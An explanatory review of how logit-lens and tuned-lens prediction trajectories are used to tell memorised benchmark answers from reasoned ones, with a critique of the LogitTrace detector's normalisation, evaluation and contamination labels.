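# Telling memorised benchmark answers from reasoned ones by how a model's prediction forms across its layers

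## What is a recalled answer, and how can a model's prediction be read layer by layer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers usually measure a language model by the share of these questions it answers correctly. Most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. A model's training data may therefore include the test questions, or close variants of them, and often the answers too. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

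*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the field has no unified definition of contamination. The survey covers exposure during pre-training (the long first phase on general text), during fine-tuning (shorter training for particular uses) and after release. Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the leaked material can be the test item word for word, a paraphrase of it, the source document behind the question, or later discussion of the benchmark, and that these inflate scores to different degrees. The inflation can be large even without a verbatim copy. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the main published detector of the kind discussed here, cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Adding paraphrased MMLU questions to Llama 2's training data raised the model's score from around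 50% to nearly 89%, close to GPT-4's.

A model that has seen a question in training can get it right by recall or by inference. Recall means producing an answer because training stored it, with little use of the steps that would derive it. Inference means working the answer out from the content of the question. The output is the same either way, so a benchmark score counts both equally. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100. The first inferred all 80 answers, and the second inferred 50 and recalled 30. On 100 new questions of equal difficulty, the first should again get about 80. The second could get anywhere from 50 to 80, depending on how many of the 30 it would have worked out anyway, which can't be determined from the original score.

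### Storing an answer and using it

Contamination does not guarantee recall. Magar and Schwartz (2022) showed this in *Data Contamination* with a controlled experiment on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words. They trained it on Wikipedia text mixed with many copies of labelled test items, such as sentences tagged with one of five grades of sentiment, but left out a random part of the test set. Then they fine-tuned the model on the task and compared its performance on the test items it had seen and those it had not.

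They measure storage with "mem", the difference between how often the model fills in the right label for seen and unseen items before fine-tuning. They measure use with "expl" (for exploitation), the difference in task accuracy between seen and unseen items after fine-tuning. Since the training items were chosen at random, any difference beyond noise must come from exposure.

With 200 copies of the contaminated data, mem reached 60% and expl almost 40%. With 100 copies diluted in a much larger body of Wikipedia text, mem was still 15% but expl fell below 1%, so the model had memorised a good number of labels with almost no benefit to its task performance. But when the test items came early in training, expl rose as high as 17% and exceeded mem. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had "implicit" memories, which helped it on the task although the fill-in test did not detect them.

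These models were small, and Magar and Schwartz warn that some results may not carry over to larger models trained on more data, so the percentages are of little use today. The distinction between storage and use still matters, because different tests address each. Checking whether a model can recite a question tests storage. Looking at how the answer forms while the model produces it comes closer to testing use, which is what distorts a score.

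One answer can also draw on both recall and inference. A model facing a competition problem may have stored the key substitution from a posted solution and still have to do the algebra. The stored material also need not be a copy of any single passage. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a memory together from passages that only partly overlap. It seems safest to treat recall and inference as the ends of a scale, on which a detector that labels every item either contaminated or clean has to set a threshold.

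### From layers to a prediction trajectory

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, that researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of processing stages, the layers, and each layer adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, gives the update as

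h_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l(h_(l−1)) + MLP_l(h′_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term transforms the result, h′_l, at each position separately. Each step adds to the stream, so the stream at any layer is the starting vector plus everything added by the layers up to that point.

At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the current token's identity, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed output matrix, W, to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

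In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed applying the same matrix to the middle layers. This is the logit lens:

p_l = softmax(h_l W)

Most versions also rescale h_l first, as the model does before its own output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's final scores depend on h_l plus the contributions of all later layers, and that the logit lens sets those contributions to zero. So p_l is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. The prediction trajectory is the sequence of these provisional predictions, one per layer, at the position just before the answer begins.

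Most of the vocabulary has nothing to do with the answer, so He and colleagues, who work with numerical problems, keep only the ten digits and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) does the same with the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. Rescaling makes trajectories easy to compare, but it discards how much probability the candidate answers hold in total. Suppose the ten digits together hold a thousandth of the total probability at some early layer, and the digit 7 has six tenths of that. After rescaling, 7 shows a confidence of 0.6, although its probability in the full prediction is only 0.0006.

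From the rescaled distribution He and colleagues compute two numbers per layer. The maximum probability is that of the leading candidate, m_l = max p_l(d), where d runs over the digits. The entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

H_l = −Σ p_l(d) log p_l(d)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability and about 2.30 when all ten are equally likely. The two measures are related but not interchangeable. If the leading digit has probability 0.55, the entropy is 1.68 when the other nine share the rest evenly and 0.69 when one other digit has all of it. The changes from one layer to the next are Δm_l = m_l − m_(l−1) and ΔH_l = H_l − H_(l−1). A confidence jump is a large positive Δm_l.

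An invented example with six layers and two items shows what these quantities can pick up.

| Layer | Item A: maximum probability | Item A: change | Item B: maximum probability | Item B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | – | 0.12 | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.43 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.88 | +0.08 | 0.31 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.70 | +0.39 |
| 6 | 0.95 | +0.03 | 0.93 | +0.23 |

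Both items start close to 0.10, the probability of a uniform guess among ten digits, and finish at 0.95 and 0.93, so the final probabilities hardly separate them. Their largest jumps are also similar in size, at 0.43 for A and 0.39 for B. The layer where the jump occurs can carry information that its size does not, because it differs between the two items. A reaches the 0.5 threshold at layer 2 and B at layer 5.

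The commitment layer depends on how it is defined. With a threshold of 0.85, it is layer 4 for item A and layer 6 for item B, which narrows the gap from three layers to two. The maximum probability also does not show which digit is most probable, and if another digit later overtakes it, the model had not committed. Kim and colleagues use prediction depth, which needs no threshold. It is the earliest layer from which the top candidate remains the model's final answer through every later layer. By that measure, item B might have settled at layer 1, if the digit that led there with a probability of only 0.12 never lost its lead.

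Jumps are routine in real trajectories. Kim and colleagues ran five models on eleven question-answering datasets and found that the probability of the eventual answer tended to rise abruptly, at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers settled slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 97% of the model-and-dataset pairs but below 0.3 in 80% of them. A sudden rise in confidence is therefore poor evidence of recall, because these models ordinarily arrive at multiple-choice answers that way. Evidence of recall has to come from a departure from that pattern.

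### How far a lens can be trusted

Training fits the output matrix to the residual stream after the last layer, so the logit lens works on earlier layers only to the extent that they encode information in the same way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the assumption that a concept at layer l already lies along the direction it will have at the output. But later layers can still rotate, amplify and mix what is there. Even a correct reading has limited meaning. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the top token at layer 10 may not stay on top in later layers, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

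Belrose and colleagues measured how badly the assumption can fail. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution from the lens differed from the average distribution at the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differ by 0.0068 bits.

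Their remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. In the notation used above,

p_l = softmax((h_l A_l + b_l) W)

The matrix A_l translates from the coding of layer l to that of the last layer, and b_l is a constant offset. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, leaving the model unchanged, to bring p_l as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Training for a full set of layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting predictions are much less biased. They also appear to rest on features that influence the model's output. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, directions whose removal changed the lens reading more also tended to change the model's output more when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

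Training a lens to match the final output is also a weakness, because it rewards the lens for showing the answer as early as possible, even before the model has reached it. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this on a prompt where the model reaches the answer "red" through an unstated intermediate, Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, which kept Mars out of the top place. The logit lens showed Mars and then red, though only in the upper layers. This is a problem for anyone using the tuned lens to find the layer where an answer settles. The problem was worse in roughly the first third of the layers, where the tuned lens's whole advantage came from the offset b_l, which is the same for every input and so does not depend on the question.

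An earlier paper, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), applied the tuned lens to ordinary text and found that very common tokens dominated the early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, against 33% at the last. Across models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top candidates. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early predictions as statistical guesses by the model. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers, which they attribute to that lens failing to decode those layers. But a tuned lens that ignored its input and had learned only average token frequencies would also produce common words. To rule out an artefact, they retrained the lens with the weight of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still among the most frequent early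 predictions. That control tests whether training overweights common tokens, but not whether the lens responds to the particular text. The findings of Gurnee and colleagues, though on different models, suggest that it may not.

The evidence is better at middle depth. Gupta and colleagues also checked the lens with a method that does not use it. They copied the internal state from a run on a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens correctly located this transition in three models and missed it in a fourth, Llama-3-8B.

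Two checks from 2026 found that choosing between the logit lens and a tuned lens made little difference. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the two lenses agreed in at least 99.2% of cases on whether the model's provisional answer was correct. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found no significant change in its results, though it describes the test as exploratory and used a single random seed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an internal state into a separate prompt and lets the model put it into words. These two methods agreed about 75% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens did not. This suggests that when the logit lens errs, it usually misses an answer that is already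 there, which would make the model appear to commit to an answer later than it does.

These results are consistent with the failures if a lens's reliability depends on both the depth and the coarseness of the question. Most lenses can show whether the correct label is ahead at mid-depth, but they are less reliable in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues built a third instrument, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned correction with the average effect that a small change at layer l has on the final layer. It recovered intermediate steps at depths where the logit lens gave fragments, but it too was noisy in about the first third, where no two of the three lenses agreed. In the toy example, item A commits at layer 2 of 6, at the edge of that region, so a similar reading from a real model would need support from something other than the lens.

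### Scoring a detector

A trajectory detector is a classifier that turns each item's trajectory into a score and flags the item as contaminated if the score passes a cutoff. The detection rate is the share of contaminated items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random contaminated item above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Lowering the cutoff raises the detection rate and usually the false positive rate too. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff.

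A detector can score well on these measures even with an inaccurate lens, as long as the lens's errors differ consistently between the two groups. Belrose and colleagues used trajectories for a different task, detecting prompts that contained a planted instruction to print a wrong answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one standard outlier-detection algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.99 with tuned-lens trajectories and 0.89 with logit-lens trajectories. A second algorithm reached 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the logit lens did better with both algorithms, scoring 0.75 against the tuned lens's 0.62 with one and 0.70 against 0.64 with the other.

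## Why might a recalled answer settle earlier than a derived one?

A trajectory detector is useful only if recalled and inferred answers form at different depths, which they are expected to do. The usual argument is that recall takes fewer steps. If a model has stored a link from a question to its answer, it only has to recognise the question and retrieve the answer. To derive the answer, it needs intermediate results. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so when one result depends on another, the model has to compute them in different layers.

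A rough formula makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose that a model needs a layers to read the question and r layers for each step, and that the answer takes k dependent steps. The answer is then ready at about layer

a + kr

If an answer that takes k steps appears at layer a + rk, then in a 32-layer model with the invented values a = 8 and r = 5, a recalled answer (k = 1) appears at layer 13 and a three-step derivation at layer 23. A cutoff at layer 18 would separate them. This works only if retrieval takes no longer than an ordinary step and the model runs its steps in sequence during a single pass through the layers. Inferring recall from an early answer also requires assuming that derived answers rarely appear early for some other reason.

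### At what depth do models retrieve what they have stored?

The idea that recall happens early goes back to work on older models. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 and BERT on 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". The rest of an idiom doesn't imply its last word, so a model that supplies that word has almost certainly memorised it. They used the logit lens to track the word's rank and probability across layers.

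They found that recall happened in two phases. In the lower and middle layers, the word climbed from a rank in the thousands to the top of the list while its probability stayed close to zero. In the last few layers, its probability jumped to more than 0.6. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the climb lasted until about layer 20, with the probability still below 0.1. This looks like early commitment if measured by rank, since the recalled word is at the top of the list a little past the middle of the network, but not if measured by maximum probability, which rises sharply only near the end.

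At the very first layers, the memorised words in GPT-2 medium had a worse average rank (about 6,000) than other predictions (about 3,000). Haviv and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gets an early boost from common word pairs, whereas an idiom has to be processed as a whole. Simple classifiers that used the layer-by-layer ranks and probabilities distinguished memorised predictions from the others with 77 to 85% accuracy, better than classifiers that used only the final output. But the other predictions were idioms that the model got wrong and snippets of Wikipedia, with no derivations among them, so the study compares recall with uncertainty rather than with inference.

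In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts, which included puzzles from linguistics olympiads. They report that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper layers mainly support reasoning. When they disabled the components they had linked to recall, accuracy fell by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the components linked to reasoning lowered accuracy by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Disabling random components of the same size lowered it by 2% on each.

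This evidence is weaker than it looks. The abstract attributes the pattern to the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the methods describe only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. If the drops are in percentage points, a 15-point drop on 30 prompts is four or five answers. The text puts reasoning in layers 17 to 27, yet the layers that cross-validation consistently assigned to reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 19 and 25 came out as recall layers. One of the sample reasoning prompts states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the model can copy the answer from the prompt. The double dissociation suggests that the two kinds of task use partly different components, but it provides little evidence about how deep those components are.

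Other attempts to locate memory in the layers disagree. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) lists earlier studies that placed factual knowledge in the lower, middle and final layers of language models. For text that models repeat word for word, *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) reports the opposite of the recall-first pattern. Menta and colleagues switched off attention in one block at a time in Pythia and GPT-Neo models, so that within that block each position could use only its own information. Doing this in deeper blocks stopped the models from reciting memorised passages and left their benchmark scores largely intact, while doing it in earlier blocks damaged their general abilities. Part of this difference is generic, because a change made early passes through more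 layers and can grow on the way, as Menta and colleagues show mathematically. The same caution applies to Haviv's team's finding that disabling early layers disrupted recall far more than disabling late ones.

The layer where a model stores a fact need not be the layer where its answer settles. A model may store a fact in an early layer, retrieve it at the position of a person's name, and carry it to the end of the prompt only many layers later. A prediction trajectory records when the fact reaches the end of the prompt, not where it was stored.

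Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured where in the network the answer arrives, using 2,256 questions about ordinary facts, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each layer, Rana averaged a model's internal states over all questions it answered the same way, for example with "Argentina", and then checked how often the state for a new question was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. All four models tested had such a one-layer jump, at depths between 47% and 71% of the network. Shifting the state towards the right answer corrected at most 1% of wrong answers before the jump, but 83 to 97% at 90% of the depth.

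Questions like these require simple recall, and the answers become readable near the middle of the network or later. This point varies between models, so a cutoff chosen for one, even as a fraction of depth, may be badly wrong for another.

The most relevant evidence comes from a study of memorised benchmark answers. Researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random or for wrong answers. One explanation is that the models had already memorised the test questions and the training made them use what they had stored. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible in the 7-billion-parameter version. They treated a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before this training but correctly afterwards, and compared the leaked questions with those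 it had answered correctly all along.

They place the trigger for retrieval in layers 18 to 20 of 28. When they restored some of those layers' weights to their values from before the reward training, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on the benchmark MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of leaks, accuracy stayed at 70%. They also followed one leaked question with the logit lens. In a run that ended in the correct answer, "4", a precursor signal appeared at layer 19, and the answer appeared at layer 23 and remained in the later layers. In a run that ended in "3", layers 23 to 25 still added evidence for "4", but not enough to change the output, so the model had stored the answer without using it. For another question, strengthening the relevant neurons brought out the correct answer only in the final two layers.

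The questions were labelled "leaked" because of a change in score, not because they were found in the training data. The original model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which seems inconsistent with selecting them because it got them wrong. Still, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which showed no sign of having memorised the tests, lacked the pattern. If Yan and colleagues have the location right, these memorised answers form in the last third of the network. That is about as deep as ordinary facts, for which Rana found the jump at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family with the same number of layers. So recalled test answers in this family don't settle early in absolute terms, though they could still settle earlier than derived ones if derivation takes more layers.

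### Does a derivation take more layers?

The first clear support came from questions that chain two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this, a model has to find John Lennon, whom the prompt does not name, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. The team removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment of the prompt, and used Patchscopes to find the first layer where each name was readable.

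In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the unnamed link appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the position of the song title, and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the end of the prompt. All six models tested had the same order, with gaps of about 4 to 9 layers. The failures also fit this order. When a model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong, copying an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to work with, could produce the right answer in up to 66% of cases. That figure uses the best choice of layers for each question, so it is a best case, not a typical gain. The gap may overstate how many layers a step takes, because it includes moving information from the song title to the end of the prompt, which a single-fact question also requires.

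The order does not hold for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same technique to questions that chain up to four facts. By the formula above, the answer should appear later with each added fact. In Llama 3 8B, it first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two facts, 4.6 for three and 4.2 for four. With four facts, it appeared before the first intermediate result, which came at layer 5.6. The pattern was less regular in GPT-J, an older model, where the answer appeared at layers 8.4, 5.1 and 9.5. GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-fact questions correctly.

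Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many associated facts in shallow layers and pick out the answer later. Liu and colleagues also report filtered results because early readings of this kind are noisy, and a name that is readable at layer 4 has not necessarily settled there. Even so, a model may not need to carry out a four-step derivation to answer a question that appears to require one. If the people and places in the question are strongly associated with the answer, the model can reach it directly through a shortcut.

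Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether harder problems use more of the network at all. They skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and measured how much this changed later computations. From these effects they calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the importance of layer l. The score rises when a model relies more on its later layers. It did not rise with the difficulty level of mathematics problems or with the number of chained facts, though they used only 20 examples per level. In an arithmetic example, the later operations drew on no deeper layers than the earlier ones. The second half of the network mostly refined the probabilities of the next token.

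The limit does not seem to be built into transformers, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps. Large pretrained models, though, seem to use a fixed amount of processing for easy and hard questions alike, which undermines the comparison the hypothesis depends on. A competition problem may need far more dependent steps than the model can carry out in one pass, which is one reason models write out a chain of thought. If the model has to answer at once, the alternative to recall is often a guess, so the trajectories compare recall with guessing and no inference takes place.

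### Memorised answers that settle late

The first measurements of prediction depth, the layer from which a model's answer no longer changes, seem to contradict the hypothesis that recalled answers settle earlier. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) studied image classifiers. At each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar internal states. Predictions settled early for typical, easy images and late for mislabelled or confusing ones.

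Learning a mislabelled training image is almost pure memorisation, since nothing in a picture of a bird supports the label "aeroplane". In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels. The networks first processed these images as members of their true class, and the memorised label overrode that class only in later layers.

Contamination usually lacks this conflict, because a leaked answer is normally the correct one. In a second experiment, which is closer to contamination, the team trained 250 networks on different random selections of the same images, so that each image was in the training data for some networks and not for others. For images that the networks usually classified correctly without having seen them, exposure made little difference to the depth at which their predictions settled. Exposure made predictions settle earlier for images that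 were ambiguous to networks that had not seen them, and later for images that looked like a different class.

If language models behave similarly, the effect of contamination depends on the question. Exposure would barely change how the prediction forms on a question the model could answer anyway. It would make the answer settle earlier on a question where the model had no clear preference, and later on a question with a tempting wrong answer. Tempting wrong answers are common in exams, because exam writers design them that way, and a leaked answer raises the score most on these questions. A detector that looks for early settling would tend to miss contamination there.

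Image classifiers are only a loose analogy for this, but experiments on text offer some support. Dankers and Titov replaced 15% of the labels in 12 language-classification tasks and trained four small models, each with 12 layers, until they had memorised the wrong labels. The models moved the mislabelled examples towards their new class gradually, over many layers. Deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalised better to new data, because there the memorised label competes most strongly with the label the model would otherwise predict.

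### What else makes an answer settle early?

Even where recalled answers settle early, early settling points to recall only if other causes are rare or have been controlled for. The most obvious other cause is that the question is easy. In the image experiments, early settling marked predictions that were easy and usually correct. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) applies a similar interpretation to language models. It measures how far each layer's provisional distribution is from the final one, and labels a token "deep-thinking" if the two become close only in the last part of the network. A high share of such tokens is supposed to indicate more effort. A trajectory detector would treat much the same observation, a distribution that stops changing early, as a sign of contamination. The measurement alone can't separate these interpretations, so researchers also need clean items that are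 as easy for the model as the suspected ones. They can't match items on the model's own score, because contamination raises it. The accuracy of other models that cannot have seen the items is a better guide to difficulty.

Common answers also tend to appear earlier. Gupta and colleagues, who found that frequent tokens rank highest in the early layers, also measured when the model's final choice first reached the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" did so at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Some of the earliest readings may come from the lens rather than the model, but they would still affect a detector that relies on the lens. In mathematics benchmarks, small whole numbers are far more common answers than large primes. If the contaminated set happens to contain more items whose answer is 2, its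 trajectories may settle earlier for that reason alone. Comparing items with the same answer removes the problem.

How early a prediction settles also depends on the token's position in the answer. For facts with three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the context, as with "City" after "New York". A detector that reads a later digit of a long number could therefore find that the prediction settled early, even if the model needed many layers to work out the first digit.

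With a fixed answer format, a model can guess almost independently of the question. On multiple-choice tests, Gupta and colleagues found that the models brought the valid letters to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network and chose among them afterwards. During that choice, Pythia-6.9B leaned towards option A at mid-depth. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. When the final answer matches such a default, it appears to have settled early, although the model has only kept its starting guess. Shuffling the options, or removing the question and keeping the format, would test for this by showing whether the same candidate still leads in the same layers.

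Fluent computation is harder to exclude. A model that has practised thousands of similar problems may have learned a procedure that takes few layers and works on numbers it has never seen. This counts as inference here because the answer depends on the content of the question, but it has the same small k as recall in the formula above. In the arithmetic example from Csordás and colleagues, later operations needed no extra depth, which suggests that models may handle several operations together. Matching problems for difficulty, answer frequency and format would not remove this cause. A fair control has to be a new problem of the same familiar type, which the model can solve just as fluently but whose answer it cannot have stored.

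## How does a trajectory detector work, and what did it find?

An early or sudden rise in confidence has too many possible causes to identify recall by itself. A classifier trained on labelled examples of memorised and reasoned answers might still find a more specific pattern. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier in *MemLens*, using trajectories from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They renamed MemLens to LogitTrace in a later version of the paper.

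### From a question to a verdict

LogitTrace puts each question into a fixed prompt, with "Problem:" before it and "Answer:" on a new line after it. The model writes no reasoning first, so it has to work out the start of the answer in one pass through its layers. The program applies the logit lens to every layer at the position just before the answer begins.

The program takes 12 numbers from each reading: the ten rescaled digit probabilities, their entropy and their maximum. (A vocabulary can hold several tokens for the same digit, so the program first adds their probabilities together.) It also takes the change in each number since the previous layer, which makes 24 numbers per layer. He and colleagues call these 24 series "channels". For a 28-layer model, each question produces a grid of 24 by 28, or 672 numbers.

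The grid covers only the start of the answer. If the answer is 204, LogitTrace tracks how the model arrives at the 2. Even that is uncertain for Llama-3.1-8B, because its tokenizer stores numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so the model would produce 204 in one step. Unless the digit groups include such tokens, LogitTrace measures the model's preference among ten single-digit tokens, none of which it would output.

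Next, the program normalises each channel of each item separately. It subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

z_l = (x_l − μ) / σ

Here x_l is the channel's value at layer l. Each item has only one value per layer in each channel, so μ and σ must be the mean and standard deviation over the layers.

The normalised grid goes into a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the layers. Each filter covers three neighbouring positions, so after three rounds of filtering, every output depends on seven consecutive layers. The network averages these outputs over all the layers and turns the averages into a probability that the item is contaminated. Based on the sizes that He and colleagues give, it has about 79,000 adjustable weights.

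He and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of the items for 15 passes and kept the version with the highest AUROC on the other 20%. To turn its probability into a verdict, they chose the cutoff that maximises Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. They don't describe a third set of items held out from these choices. If the published rates come from the 20%, they tuned the detector to those items, and if the rates come from all the items, they had trained it on most of them. Either way, the rates are probably somewhat better than they would be on new items. They also fixed every random seed for the classifier at the same value, so the results don't show how much another training run would differ.

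### What normalisation removes

Normalisation removes the confidence itself from the input to LogitTrace's network, although the method is usually described as catching answers on which the model settles early and with high confidence. The invented items A and B from the first section show what information remains.

| Layer | Item A: maximum probability | Item A: normalised | Item B: maximum probability | Item B: normalised |
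|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −2.00 | 0.12 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.52 | 0.14 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +0.33 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.88 | +0.60 | 0.31 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.92 | +0.74 | 0.70 | +0.98 |
| 6 | 0.95 | +0.84 | 0.93 | +1.73 |

The timing of the rise is preserved. A rises early, so it spends most of the layers on a low plateau just above its mean, while B rises late and ends on a high peak. The network can distinguish these shapes even though it averages over depth at the end, because the height each reaches depends on when it rises.

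Normalisation removes the absolute level of probability. A third item might have a maximum probability that goes from 0.112 through 0.155, 0.180, 0.188 and 0.192 to 0.195. Its normalised values would be exactly those of item A, although the model never gives any digit as much as a fifth of the probability. The same happens to the ten digit channels, since each is normalised with its own mean and standard deviation. A digit that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 and one that climbs from 0.010 to 0.018 along a curve of the same shape give the network identical inputs, so it can't directly read which digit is most probable.

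Normalisation also makes the values at early layers depend on later ones. Both items have a maximum probability of 0.12 at layer 1, but their normalised values there are −2.00 and −0.91, entirely because their probabilities differ at later layers. An apparent difference in the early layers of a normalised trajectory may therefore originate much deeper in the model.

### Which items counted as contaminated

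A trained detector depends on accurate labels, which here mark each item as contaminated or clean. The contaminated items come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for 1983 to 2024 and from Math500, a selection of 500 competition problems. The clean items come from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues counted Math500 as clean and took contaminated items only from AIME.

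They used only some of the problems from the two contaminated sources. In the first version of the paper, they report prompting the model and collecting the completions "that exactly match the gold answer". In the later version, they describe the contaminated items as problems that the model could complete. The main results are the same in both versions, so only the description changed.

The difference between the two descriptions matters because, if an item counted as contaminated whenever the model gave the right answer, the detector might be recognising competence. Continuing the original text is better evidence that the model memorised the item. One result favours this second description. A simple baseline, which flags an item when the model's completion matches the reference exactly, catches 100% of the contaminated items for all four models, so it is evidently the same test that produced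 the labels. When He and colleagues reworded the problems, the baseline's detection rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 16.7%. This drop suggests that the baseline tests wording, since rewording leaves the mathematics unchanged and a test of correct answers should have held up much better.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, provide an outside check on three of the same models. They cut off each problem partway, let the model continue, and counted how often it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly. These are the rates with the first 60% of the text as the prompt:

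| Benchmark | Label in LogitTrace | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | contaminated (clean for Llama) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | contaminated | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | clean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | clean | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | clean | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This broadly supports the labels for the two Qwen models. The support is weaker for Llama, at least on AIME 2024, the most recent exam that He and colleagues used as a source of contaminated items. With 80% of the text as the prompt, Llama completed 13.3% of AIME 2024 (four problems) and 10.0% of AIME 2025 (three problems). Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 from the same share. Evidently a model can predict how some problems end without having seen them, so a label based on completion depends on how much of the problem the prompt contains.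 Llama may know older AIME problems better, since they have been online for much longer.

Some of the reasons given for the clean labels are wrong. He and colleagues state that the three clean benchmarks came out after the Qwen models, and that MATH-500 came out after Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Wu and colleagues trace MATH-500 to a dataset from 2021 and Minerva Math to a paper from 2022. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, about two months before the release of Qwen3-8B. The dates therefore can't prove that the labels are right, though the completion rates suggest that most of them are. The dates also don't show that the models trained on these problems.

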